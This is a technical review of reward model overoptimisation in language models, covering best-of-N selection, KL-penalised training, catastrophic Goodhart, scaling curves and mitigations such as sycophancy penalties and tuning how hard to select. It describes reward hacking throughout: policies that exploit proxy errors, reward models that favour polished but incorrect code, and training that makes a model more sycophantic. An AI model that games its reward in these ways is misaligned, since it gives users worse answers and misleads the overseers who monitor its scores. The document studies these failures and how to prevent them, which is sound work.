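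The cancellation works only if exp(beta × error) has a finite average. Laplace errors of scale 1 meet this condition when beta is below 1. As beta approaches 1 in the example with half-correct answers, the share of correct answers approaches 73%, the same plateau as under best-of-N. For heavy-tailed errors, the average is infinite at every positive beta, so the tilt doesn't exist.

Kwa and colleagues show that when large errors are likely enough, a policy can instead gain a lot of proxy reward while diverging very little from the base policy. Suppose an error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A policy could copy the base policy 99% of the time and otherwise produce a response with an error above 1,000, which raises the average proxy reward by at least 10. The base policy produces such responses only once in a billion, but the divergence is only 0.15 nats because the new policy rarely uses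 them. A policy that produced errors above a million once in 100,000 responses would achieve the same gain with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the first policy's divergence would be about 5,000 nats.

The proxy reward can therefore be arbitrarily high while the divergence is close to zero and the true reward is no higher than the base policy's. The researchers call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. The result would look ideal to a developer who monitored only the proxy reward and the divergence.

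This proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the divergence would more likely grow together, in which case the true reward might still rise. A bounded reward function also rules out the catastrophe.

The researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed. They then searched for text that Starling would score highly. If the chat model gave the highest-scoring text they found in 1% of its responses, the KL divergence would rise by 13 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03. They take this as a sign that the reward model's errors are also light-tailed, but note that the errors are probably not independent of quality.

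That caveat mattered when Gui, Shao and colleagues tested Starling, among other reward models, on the MBPP+ programming problems. Using Starling to pick the best of 32 responses gave a share of correct programs 16.5 percentage points lower than taking a single random response. Light tails did not prevent this drop, because Starling tended to score incorrect programs above correct ones.

### The first scaling curves

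Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation using a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard, because human ratings were too expensive. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. As they optimised against each proxy, the gold score typically rose and then fell.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score followed two curves, whose coefficients a and b depend on the reward model:

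- best-of-N: gold score = d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that d, where the divergence is four times as large. If the peak were at N = 16, for example, the gain would be gone by about N = 4,200. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data up to N = 1,000, then confirmed that it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

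Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller policy's.

A KL penalty gave no measurable benefit over stopping training early. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. They also point out that independent, normally distributed errors in the learned reward can't explain their curves, because such errors would never make the gold score fall.

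A similar decline occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the curve used for reinforcement learning to methods that train directly on comparisons, with win rates judged by GPT-4 replacing the gold score. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic function of the divergence.

### How much the comparison data can support

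Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they find that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

In their model, true rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. Two separate limits produce the formula:

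1. A policy within K nats of the base policy can't raise the average of a normal reward by more than σ × √(2K). Best-of-16 uses 1.84 nats, which gives a limit of 1.92σ. Even with a perfect reward model, it gains 1.77σ.
2. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The policy has no information about any other response, so it can't do better than pick the best of these. This limits the gain to σ × √(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

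The smaller limit applies no matter how developers use the comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a proxy that come within a constant factor of this limit, whether or not the labels are noisy.

They conclude that K should grow in line with log(pM). With 300,000 comparisons and a p of one in a thousand, the two limits meet at 6.4 nats, or about best-of-1,600. Ten times as much data would raise the limit on the gain from 3.6σ to 4.2σ. But p is a theoretical quantity that nobody has measured for a real dataset, so the formula describes how the budget should grow, not how large it should be.

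In their experiment, a reward model with 70 billion parameters served as the gold standard and labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses. The proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each amount of data, the researchers scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached at any N.

For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. A line in log M explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. The advantage of √(log M) was clearer for the two larger proxies. Results for the exponential tilt were nearly the same.

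The experiment is good evidence that returns to more data diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The researchers added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Some of the improvement may come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons. They also chose the best N for each dataset, which tests the dependence on M but not what happens when K is the tighter limit. They used no human ratings and did not train a policy.

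The theory doesn't predict a decline either. The proof uses a calibrated proxy to reach the limit, and optimising such a proxy can't lower the true reward on average. Optimising further than the data can support would then neither raise nor lower it. The declines that Gao and colleagues observed must come from reward models that overrate some of their highest-scoring responses.

### How often quality declines in practice

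Best-of-N rarely reduced correctness in the 65 combinations of reward model and task that Gui, Shao and colleagues tested. They compared the four highest-scoring of the 32 responses to each prompt with all 32, and the top four were correct less often in only six combinations, all on MBPP+. The other tasks covered mathematics, science questions, general knowledge and following instructions.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Ranks a correct program above an incorrect one | Best N | Correctness lost from best N to N = 32 (points) |
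|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 53.7% | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 51.4% | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron 340B | 47.7% | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46.4% | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2 7B | 45.2% | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling 7B | 38.7% | 1 | 16.5 |

The four reward models that ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly did best at N = 1, and the two just above half did best at N = 2. This agrees with the rule that best-of-2 helps only if correct responses win more than half of their comparisons. The largest reward model in the study is among these six, so size alone did not prevent overoptimisation.

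The incorrect programs with the highest scores looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and more likely to be valid code with a description of what the function does, but less likely to include examples or tests. These reward models may therefore have rewarded the appearance of good code, although the researchers stress that they have shown only a correlation.

The base policy also mattered. Among programs written by Llama 3 8B, those that Eurus scored highest were correct more often than average, by 13.0 points, but among programs by Claude 3 Haiku, the top-scoring ones were correct less often than average, by 12.7 points. A developer who changes the base policy therefore can't assume that the old value of N is still safe.

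In their controlled experiment with 256 answers per problem, Gui, Shao and colleagues tested four reward models on two sets of mathematics problems, with and without the question. Only one of the 16 combinations showed a clear decline. This was the Tulu-3 case on MATH-500 described earlier, where the peak moved from N = 64 to N = 4. With the question included, seven of the eight curves peaked before N = 256, but the later losses were only 0.1 to 0.7 points, too small to distinguish from chance. For these models, strong selection seems to waste computation more than it does harm.

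The researchers used their comparison of top-scoring and average responses as an audit. They split the prompts for each task in half. If the top-scoring responses in one half were worse than average, they found the best N for that half and capped N in the other half at that value. Otherwise they kept N = 32. The cap raised correctness by an average of 0.85 points across all 65 combinations and 9.2 points across the six failing ones.

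The audit was slightly better than ordinary ranking accuracy at predicting where a cap would help, but the difference was within the margin of error. A softer form of selection, with its strength tuned on the same labelled data, gained almost as much as the cap. The spread of the top scores, which requires no labels, was a poor predictor, as the two normal examples with identical scores would lead us to expect.

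### Is overoptimisation the normal outcome?

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that a strong Goodhart effect is plausibly the default under strong optimisation. They reason that good outcomes require narrow conditions on the error, and that nobody can show that a real system meets these conditions or predict the point at which further optimisation becomes harmful. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on how hard they optimise.

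The known guarantees are narrow because most assume independent errors, which real reward models probably don't have. But a reward model outside these guarantees may still work well. In the simulations where errors were largest on the best responses, the errors weren't independent either, yet R rose up to N = 512 at every level of correlation. Not knowing the shape of the error is a reason for caution, but it doesn't make harmful shapes more likely than harmless ones.

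The experiments tested different things, which may explain why their results seem to disagree. Gao and colleagues optimised much harder, up to N = 60,000, against proxies that were mostly far smaller than the gold model. They measured a continuous score, in which a small decline is easy to see. Gui, Shao and colleagues stopped at N = 32 for most comparisons, used reward models released for general use, and counted a decline only if it was statistically clear. Both sets of results are consistent with the view that quality usually rises at the optimisation strengths practical for best-of-N, and may fall when optimisation is much stronger.

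Maier and colleagues are right that no test at limited strength can locate every breaking point at higher strengths. But within the tested range, the audit used half of the prompts to find most of the failures in advance. At these strengths, overoptimisation seems to be a fault of particular reward models on particular tasks, and developers can avoid it by testing each combination of reward model and task before they choose N.

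That conclusion rests on tasks with an answer key, where a developer could often use a program that checks answers as the reward. Learned rewards matter most for qualities such as helpfulness or good judgement, which no program can check. To run the same audit for these qualities, developers would need people to rate the highest-scoring responses, and those raters may share the biases that the reward model learned.

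## Does selection predict what training does?

The covariance rule describes what happens when a sampling rule reweights a fixed set of responses. Training instead changes the model's parameters, but selection still predicts the result of KL-penalised training if training reaches its optimum. That optimum is the exponential tilt, which Gui and colleagues place in the same class of reweightings as best-of-N, so Theorem 1 gives the change in any property.

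Shapira and colleagues note that their formula describes best-of-N exactly but describes training only in an idealised limit. That limit requires training to converge, the model to be flexible enough, the reward to stay fixed, and the run to sample the relevant responses often enough for the model to learn from them.

### Do trained models behave like tilts?

Tilting by one reward multiplies each base probability by exp(beta × r₁), and tilting by a second multiplies it by exp(beta × r₂). Tilting by their sum multiplies it by both factors. If models trained separately on the two rewards are exact tilts, a developer can therefore predict the model trained on the sum by multiplying the two models' probability ratios relative to the base model.

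Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, tested this with small language models, mostly built on Qwen3-0.6B. They combined the separately trained models token by token and compared the result with new models trained on the combined rewards. In one test, the separate models had learned to answer mathematics problems correctly and to control response length. The combination predicted the new model's accuracy to within 1.3 percentage points and its average response length to within 15 tokens. The best single model missed by up to 10 points or 88 tokens.

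The prediction was closer than the base policy to the trained model, measured by KL divergence, for all 43 combined rewards in the sets trained with GRPO or PPO. With DPO, it was closer for only 13 of 32, although it still recovered most of the gain in reward. Two policies can therefore earn similar rewards while behaving differently.

The strength of training was harder to predict than its direction. Some training recipes discard the scale of the reward, so doubling every score would not double beta. Hamidieh and colleagues had to rescale those predictions to match how far the separate models had moved.

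These results are good evidence that the effects of training combine as tilts do, but they don't show that each model had reached the tilt of its own reward. The effects would combine just as well if every run had stopped halfway to its tilt. Hamidieh and colleagues also didn't test whether the method predicts unintended effects, such as rare failures missing from the samples.

Adding a length penalty partway through training violates the assumption that the reward is fixed. The penalty may also shift optimisation from length to another property that varies with it, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) names sycophancy and expressed confidence as the likeliest candidates.

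### Responses the base policy rarely gives

In principle, selection and training can both reach any allowed response, because a language model normally gives every allowed sequence some positive probability (Wahi, 2026, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*). But a training run can't reinforce a response that it never samples.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by rewarding models for producing one exact film quotation, with a penalty for length.

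| Model | Quotation before training | Quotation after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

If we ignore the length penalty, the tilt multiplies the odds of the quotation by exp(beta), whatever the starting odds. Qwen2-7B's odds rose about 27,000-fold. The same factor would have raised Qwen2-1.5B's probability of giving the quotation to about 99%, but its odds only a little more than doubled, probably because its training included too few rewarded responses. When Clay and colleagues first taught it the quotation, raising its starting probability to 8%, the same training increased it to 92.5%.

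Partial credit can overcome this obstacle. Suppose a solution needs three independent steps, and the base policy gets each one right 1% of the time. Complete solutions occur once in a million responses, so a batch of 10,000 will almost certainly contain none. But about 300 responses will get at least one step right. If each correct step earns a point, the policy can learn from those 300. A tilt with a beta of 9.2 would raise the success rate on each step to 99% and the rate of complete solutions to 97%.

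Clay and colleagues compared two rewards on one problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it in 3.9% of attempts before training, 10.2% after training with a right-or-wrong reward, and 92.2% after training with partial credit for intermediate steps. They conclude that a detailed, accurate reward can teach behaviour that the base policy almost never shows.

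The experiment supports a weaker claim. The model initially answered correctly in 3.9% of attempts, so using an answer checker to pick the best of 64 samples would also return a correct answer about 92% of the time. When the researchers first trained the model away from the answer until it appeared in none of 128 attempts, training with either reward failed to bring the answer back, although partial credit still rose.

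The gap between the methods may be larger on other tasks. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that matching its trained models would take between a million and 100 million samples per prompt, compared with the 100 to 1,000 it quotes from earlier work on mathematics. The estimate extrapolates fitted lines far beyond the data and starts from an early training checkpoint instead of the base policy.

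### Selection repeated many times

A training run repeatedly samples responses from the model and updates the model on them. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) describes this as two loops. The outer loop samples a batch of responses from the current model, and the inner loop takes several gradient steps on that batch, weighting each response by its reward. With only one step per batch, the method is REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm.

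If the model learns each round's distribution perfectly, repeated rounds of best-of-N are equivalent to one round with a larger N. After one round, the chance that a response's reward falls below the base model's u-quantile is u^N. A second round raises that to the power N, giving u^(N²). Three rounds of best-of-4 therefore produce the same distribution as one round of best-of-64.

In the earlier example with bare and explained corrections, agreement starts at 50% and would rise to 77% after one round of best-of-4, then fall to 44% after two and 4% after three. The policy changes between rounds, while N and the reward stay the same.

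Ten rounds of best-of-4 correspond to best-of-1,048,576, which is far more samples than anyone would draw for a user's query. Training can therefore reach a reversal that best-of-N tests at ordinary values of N would miss, but it still needs to sample the rare high-scoring responses in the early rounds, before selection has made them common.

Repeated tilts add up in the same way, so ten rounds at beta = 0.1 equal one at beta = 1. A KL penalty towards the original base policy limits the total, because the best policy is then the same tilt however long training lasts. But Hamidieh and colleagues note that developers sometimes train without this penalty. Selection strength then keeps growing with the length of the run, and the covariance at the start may be a poor guide to the behaviour at the end.

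### Updates that carry over to other prompts

Unlike best-of-N selection, training on one prompt can change a model's behaviour on other prompts. This happened in the arithmetic experiment by Soubki and colleagues, and perhaps in the PPO checkpoint that became more sycophantic.

Random rewards give an unusually clean test because they have no covariance with any property of the response, so selection predicts no change on average. Clay and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned OLMo 3 model on random rewards using only 100 mathematics prompts. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 86% to about 32% by step 400. Its scores for general knowledge and following instructions fell by only 2 or 3 points. With 10,000 mixed prompts, all three abilities collapsed at around the same step.

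Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by contrast, improved at mathematics when trained with random rewards on a narrow set of prompts. Clay and colleagues suggest that random rewards reinforce whatever a model already tends to say, which helps if those answers are usually right. But with unlimited samples the random updates would cancel out, so the changes must come from chance variation in finite batches or from details of the algorithm, neither of which the covariance rule includes.

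### Filtering responses from all prompts together

Developers who fine-tune a model on its best responses can choose the best for each prompt or the best across all prompts. Choosing across all prompts also favours prompts whose responses tend to score higher, which can reverse whether the behaviour increases or decreases.

Suppose a developer draws 100 responses to each of two prompts and keeps 80 of the 200 for fine-tuning. The model learns the kept responses perfectly and treats the prompts separately.

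| | Base agreement | Score if agreeing | Score if correcting | Agreement after keeping 40 per prompt | Agreement after keeping the best 80 overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 80% | 8 | 7 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt 2 | 50% | 1 | 4 | 0% | 50% |
| Average | 65% | | | 50% | 75% |

Filtering within each prompt lowers average agreement by 15 points, because agreement falls more on the second prompt than it rises on the first. Filtering overall raises average agreement by 10 points. The 80 highest scores all belong to agreeing answers to the first prompt, so the model gets no training on the second, where the reward favours correction. If learning carried over between prompts, agreement on the second prompt might rise too.

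There is also little reason to trust score comparisons between prompts, because reward models learn only from score gaps between responses to the same prompt. Subtracting each prompt's average score before filtering removes any constant difference between prompts. In the example, this would also restore the 15-point fall.

### Three methods with the same faulty reward

Wahi compares selection, flexible training and prompt changes in a calculation with five possible responses. Proxy A overrates two rare, poor responses, while proxy B overrates the worst response, which is also the most common.

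| Response | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The base policy's average true reward is 0.31. The exponential tilt represents flexible training. A stand-in for prompt changes can shift probability only by a limited amount and along one fixed direction, either towards the rare responses or towards the common one.

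Under proxy A, the true reward peaks at 0.68 with best-of-8, drops below its starting value at N = 87 and approaches 0.10 as response e becomes dominant. With the tilt, the true reward peaks at 0.67 at a beta of about 6 and falls to 0.40 at a beta of 20, the highest beta Wahi calculated. With the prompt-like method, it ends at 0.60, apparently avoiding the worst of the decline.

The restricted method appears safe because its budget is limited. It ends with an average proxy reward of 0.79, and at that proxy reward both best-of-9 and the tilt have a higher true reward (0.68 and 0.67). Best-of-N does not always beat the tilt, however. At a proxy reward of 0.93, best-of-64 has a true reward of 0.354 and the tilt has 0.358.

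All three methods lower the true reward under proxy B. Even best-of-2 cuts it to 0.18, a tilt with a beta of 20 cuts it to 0.09, and the prompt-like method cuts it to 0.04. Limiting how far a method can move the policy does little to prevent this when the faulty reward favours something the model already does half the time.

The covariance rule correctly predicts the initial direction in both cases. Under the base policy, the covariance between true and proxy reward is about +0.10 for proxy A and −0.03 for proxy B.

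### Is reinforcement learning riskier than best-of-N?

AI safety researchers argued about this in the comments on a forum post by Buck (2022), *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*. A commenter called davidad argued that reinforcement learning is more dangerous than filtering the model's existing outputs. Human raters reward answers that look well reasoned, and in ordinary text such answers tend to be coherent and accurate. He expected reinforcement learning to break this connection by producing answers that only look well reasoned. Filtering would keep the connection, so the chosen answers would be more likely to be good.

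Buck replied with the equivalence argument for training with a KL penalty. To tell which method does more harm at a given proxy reward, we would need to know how the raters' scores and true quality vary together.

Sam Marks offered a counterexample, worked out with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas. A model blends three modules: one makes its output both true and persuasive, one only true, and one only persuasive. Training can change only the weights of the blend, which must sum to one. The weights start equal. The first two modules have an average strength of 1 and the third 1.5, and each module's strength has a standard deviation of 1, so the base model averages 0.67 for truth and 0.83 for persuasiveness.

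Best-of-8 on persuasiveness raises persuasiveness to 1.5 and truth to 1.0. Training for persuasiveness without a KL penalty puts all the weight on the third module, which also raises persuasiveness to 1.5 but reduces truth to 0.

The exact tilt with the same persuasiveness has a truth score of 1.0, as best-of-8 does, so the harm in this example comes from the model's inability to represent the tilt. Paul Christiano made a similar point in reply, adding that with a KL penalty, only such a limit on the model can cause this mismatch. Marks doubted that his example explained the overoptimisation seen in practice, because overoptimisation also occurs under best-of-N.

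Buck noted that in the scaling experiments by Gao and colleagues, proxy and gold scores were related in a similar way under reinforcement learning and best-of-N, which suggests similar harm at equal proxy reward. Another commenter, LawrenceC, replied that at equal proxy reward in those experiments, the reinforcement learning policies had moved much further from the base policy in KL divergence. He added that reinforcement learning regularly finds sentences that best-of-N would need about 10 trillion draws to match, but he doubted that best-of-10-trillion would be safe either.

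The KL comparison weakens Buck's theoretical argument but not his empirical one. The tilt has the lowest KL divergence of any policy with the same average proxy reward. If the trained policies diverged more than best-of-N did, they can't have been at the tilt. The gold scores were still similar, so the extra divergence did no obvious harm.

A lower divergence isn't always safer. LawrenceC imagined a million normal sentences with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, plus one adversarial sentence with a reward of 100,000. Best-of-100 returns the adversarial sentence in about one of every 10,000 outputs, and its other outputs average 99. Its overall average is 109, with a divergence of 3.6 nats. A tilt can reach the same average with a divergence of only 0.003 nats. It returns the adversarial sentence in about one of every 1,700 outputs and barely changes the relative probabilities of the normal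 sentences, so its other outputs average 50. If the normal scores are accurate, the tilt is much worse than best-of-100 at the same proxy reward.

Erik Jenner suspected that filtering seems safer partly because people rarely filter hard enough to match a trained model's score. Rohin Shah expected filtering to be more prone than training to failures at the extremes, because filtering can raise the score only by finding more extreme outputs, while training can change how the model produces its outputs.

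Davidad also questioned whether the experiments addressed his concern. He compared the gold reward model to a person clicking thumbs up or down, and his concern was the difference between that click and what a research group would conclude with unlimited time. Experiments that use a gold reward model as the true reward can't measure that difference.

### The same property under both methods

Few experiments measure the same property under both best-of-N and training. Gui and colleagues did so for response length, which their reward was not meant to change. Several training methods reached win rates comparable to best-of-8 only by changing length much more than best-of-8 did. The estimated KL divergence did not reflect these differences, so a developer who monitored divergence alone could have missed them.

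Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, made a more detailed comparison using an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The property measured was whether an image matched its prompt. One version of the model had been trained by reinforcement learning, with an automatic object detector as the reward. Bhatnagar compared single images from this version with the best of several images from the base model, on 398 prompts the trained version had never seen.

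About four fifths of the prompts did not specify where objects should be. On these, a person looking through up to three images from the base model found a correct one about as often as a single image from the trained model was correct. On prompts that did specify positions, such as one object to the left of another, people found a correct image among eight from the base model for 52% of prompts, while 92% of single images from the trained model were correct.

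Much of the gain therefore came from images that the base model already produced fairly often and that training made more common. Some of the gain was on prompts that the base model rarely, if ever, solved. With 128 attempts per prompt, the trained model solved 20 prompts that the base model did not, and missed 3 that the base model solved. With 1,024 attempts per prompt, the base model solved half of those 20.

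The size of the overall gap between best-of-16 and the trained model depended on the judge. For best-of-16, a separate vision-language model chose the image. In Bhatnagar's main test, which required two automatic judges to agree, best-of-16 scored 9.3 percentage points below a single image from the trained model. When people judged the images, the gap was 5.5 points in one check and 6.5 in another. Scores from a detector similar to the training reward exaggerated the trained model's lead, while scores from a judge similar to the model that picked the best-of-16 images showed no lead.

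## Ways to change the direction or limit the shift

Developers who expect optimisation to make a behaviour worse can change the reward, optimise less against it, or change the rule that turns scores into choices. If the behaviour gets worse from the first step, optimising less only limits the damage, so improving the behaviour requires a different reward or rule.

### The smallest penalty that stops a rise

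To keep optimisation from making agreement with false beliefs more common, a developer can subtract a fixed penalty, lambda, from the reward of every response that agrees. Shapira and colleagues work out how large lambda must be under the exponential tilt.

The tilt alone multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, where m₁ is the average weight exp(beta × r) of agreeing responses and m₀ that of the rest. The penalty multiplies the weight of every agreeing response by exp(−beta × lambda), so agreement keeps its base odds when exp(beta × lambda) equals m₁/m₀. If m₁ is smaller than m₀, agreement falls without any penalty. The smallest sufficient penalty (Theorem 6) is therefore

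lambda = max(0, (1/beta) × log(m₁/m₀))

If m₁ is 4, m₀ is 2 and beta is 1, lambda is log 2, or about 0.69. If the base share of agreement is 50%, the tilt alone would raise it to 67%, and the penalty keeps it at 50%.

The penalised tilt has the lowest KL divergence from the original tilt of any policy that doesn't raise agreement. The penalty reduces the weight of every agreeing response by the same factor, so it changes the balance between agreeing responses and corrections but not the relative likelihood of responses within either group. In this example, the KL divergence is 0.06 nats. If the original reward scored clearer responses higher within each group, the penalised reward still does.

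The right penalty usually depends on beta. When beta is small, the penalty is close to the mean reward gap, which was 0.7 in the example where agreement scored 1, bare corrections 0 and rare explained corrections 3. In that example, the formula gives a penalty of 0.40 at beta = 0.5. Above about 0.93, no penalty is needed because agreement falls below its base share without one.

A penalty calculated for the tilt may do nothing under best-of-N, so developers need to check whether it changes the ranking of responses. In the same example, subtracting 0.40 leaves agreement with a reward of 0.60, still between the rewards for the two kinds of correction. The ranking doesn't change, so best-of-4 still returns agreement 77% of the time. A penalty just above 1 would rank agreement last and cut its share to 6%.

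Theorem 6 sets a separate penalty for each prompt. Calculating these penalties would take a lot of computation, and they might not generalise to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts with a false belief. It keeps average agreement from rising, but agreement can still rise on some prompts. Suppose two prompts both start at 50% agreement, and at beta = 1 keeping it there requires penalties of 2 and 0. A shared penalty of 1 gives 73% agreement on the first and 27% on the second.

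Both versions stop agreement from rising above its base share, but a model that agreed too often before optimisation would still do so afterwards. Lowering the share below that takes a larger penalty.

### Detecting the behaviour

The penalty also needs a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief. If the detector flagged all agreement, the penalty would also apply when the model agreed with users who are right. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a language-model judge, a small trained classifier or a probe (a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input) as the detector. They warn that implied agreement is hard to recognise and that optimisation may exploit the detector's mistakes.

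Even random detector mistakes can make the penalty ineffective when selection is strong. In the original muscle example, agreement adds one point to the reward, so lambda is 1 at every beta. If the detector misses a fifth of agreeing answers, agreement rises from 50% to 57% at beta = 1, compared with 73% without a penalty. At beta = 4, it rises to 92%, compared with 98% without one, because the tilt gives much more weight to the answers the detector missed.

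A developer can estimate this problem in advance by having people check the highest-scoring responses that the detector didn't flag. Under best-of-N, every response the user sees comes from the base policy, so a sample from that policy shows which mistakes selection could favour. Training can make new kinds of response common, and people need to check those separately.

In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tested a similar penalty under best-of-N. They trained a probe on the reward model's activations for about 400 labelled examples, and it classified 94% of held-out examples correctly. In the factual examples, they labelled an answer sycophantic only if both the user and the answer were wrong, to avoid penalising agreement with true statements.

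They subtracted the probe's score from the reward, scaled so that its standard deviation among responses to the same prompt averaged three quarters of the reward's. They then had the language model OpenChat-3.5 comment on 300 poems. They measured sycophancy as how often the feedback became more positive when the user liked the poem, minus how often it became more positive when the user disliked it.

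With UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, sycophancy increased as N rose towards 32, but decreased when the penalty was added. A second reward model, Starling-RM, reduced sycophancy on 100 poems even without the penalty, and the penalty reduced it further. Whether best-of-N needs the penalty therefore depends on the reward model.

Best-of-N selection may not predict the effect of reinforcement learning against the same reward model. Using Starling-RM to select among OpenChat-3.5's responses reduced sycophancy, but when developers trained OpenChat-3.5 by reinforcement learning against Starling-RM, the resulting model was slightly more sycophantic than OpenChat-3.5. However, 100 poems are too few to rule out chance as the cause of such a small increase.

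The UltraRM experiment is good evidence that a penalty can reverse a behaviour's direction. It is weaker evidence that the method would work elsewhere, because one of the probe's training sets also consisted of feedback on poems. Papadatos and Freedman left the penalty's effect on other qualities for future work, so we don't know whether the selected feedback was otherwise as good.

Shapira and colleagues later presented their theorem as a formal basis for this method. But Papadatos and Freedman based the size of their penalty on the spread of the scores rather than on m₁ and m₀, so they didn't test the minimal correction. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested it either, and they leave open whether it preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder penalty. Any penalty on one property may also shift optimisation towards a correlated one, an effect known as reward bias substitution.

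### Choosing how hard to select

When quality rises and then falls, developers can stop at the peak. Khalaf and colleagues do this with an algorithm called HedgeTune:

1. Collect a sample of responses and give each one a proxy reward and a true reward.
2. Replace each proxy reward with its quantile.
3. Find the selection strength at which a little more selection would leave the average true reward unchanged.

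If Q(u) is the average true reward at quantile u, the third step for best-of-N means solving

∫ Q(u) × (1 + N log u) × u^(N−1) du = 0, for u from 0 to 1

The factor (1 + N log u) × u^(N−1) is the derivative of the best-of-N weight with respect to N.

If the correct answers are exactly those between the 45th and 95th percentiles of the proxy reward, best-of-N returns a correct answer with probability 0.95^N − 0.45^N. This probability is highest at N = 3.7, which HedgeTune rounds to 4.

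HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-N, which chooses at random among N draws but favours the higher-scoring ones. With N fixed, HedgeTune adjusts how strongly the choice depends on the score. At the best setting, true reward and proxy quantile have zero covariance under the selected distribution. This condition comes from applying the earlier rule about the effect of slightly more selection to true reward.

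Khalaf and colleagues also propose *Best-of-Poisson*, which draws a random number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, samples that many responses, and returns the highest-scoring one. If the proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the exponential tilt's at the same average reward. The table compares these methods on the example above.

| Method | Draws per question | Correct answers |
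|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 | 64 | 4% |
| Soft best-of-64, tuned | 64 | 73% |
| Best-of-Poisson, tuned | 4.3 on average | 73% |
| Best-of-4 | 4 | 77% |

Soft best-of-N prevents most of the damage from drawing too many responses. But ordinary best-of-N with a tuned N does slightly better here, using a sixteenth of the computation. Softening helps most when N is already fixed at a high value.

Khalaf and colleagues found a similar benefit in an artificial test with 60,000 responses to one prompt. They made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the highest scores, where they reversed the relationship. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, tuned soft best-of-N achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N at about 50 or more draws. Both methods used the same N, so the comparison doesn't show that soft selection beats best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

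They also trained small proxy models, with 44 million parameters, on comparisons labelled by a larger gold reward model, and tested these proxies on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. Where best-of-N overoptimised the proxy, tuning N or the softness of the choice avoided the decline in gold reward. Where the proxy was wrong from the start, the best setting returned the base policy, so tuning the strength can't make such a proxy useful.

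HedgeTune needs true rewards for its sample. A developer who could measure those might prefer to optimise them directly, but doing so for every user's question is often too expensive. Khalaf and colleagues suggest measuring them once, with a larger reward model or a language-model judge. The chosen strength then depends on how accurate that model's scores are, and may not suit prompts unlike those in the sample.

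A point where the derivative is zero may also be a low point, or only one of several peaks. Developers can avoid this problem by using the same labelled responses to calculate the expected result for every N. Capping N after checking the top-scoring responses, as in the audit described earlier, is simpler still. In training, a KL penalty limits selection strength, though it can fail when errors are heavy-tailed.

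### Limiting how much weight a high score gets

*Pessimistic* selection treats very high scores as less trustworthy. In 2025, Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed a pessimistic rule that penalises *chi-squared divergence*. This measure squares how much more likely a policy makes each response, so it penalises large increases much more heavily than KL divergence does. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) describes the resulting weights as proportional to the reward rather than to its exponential.

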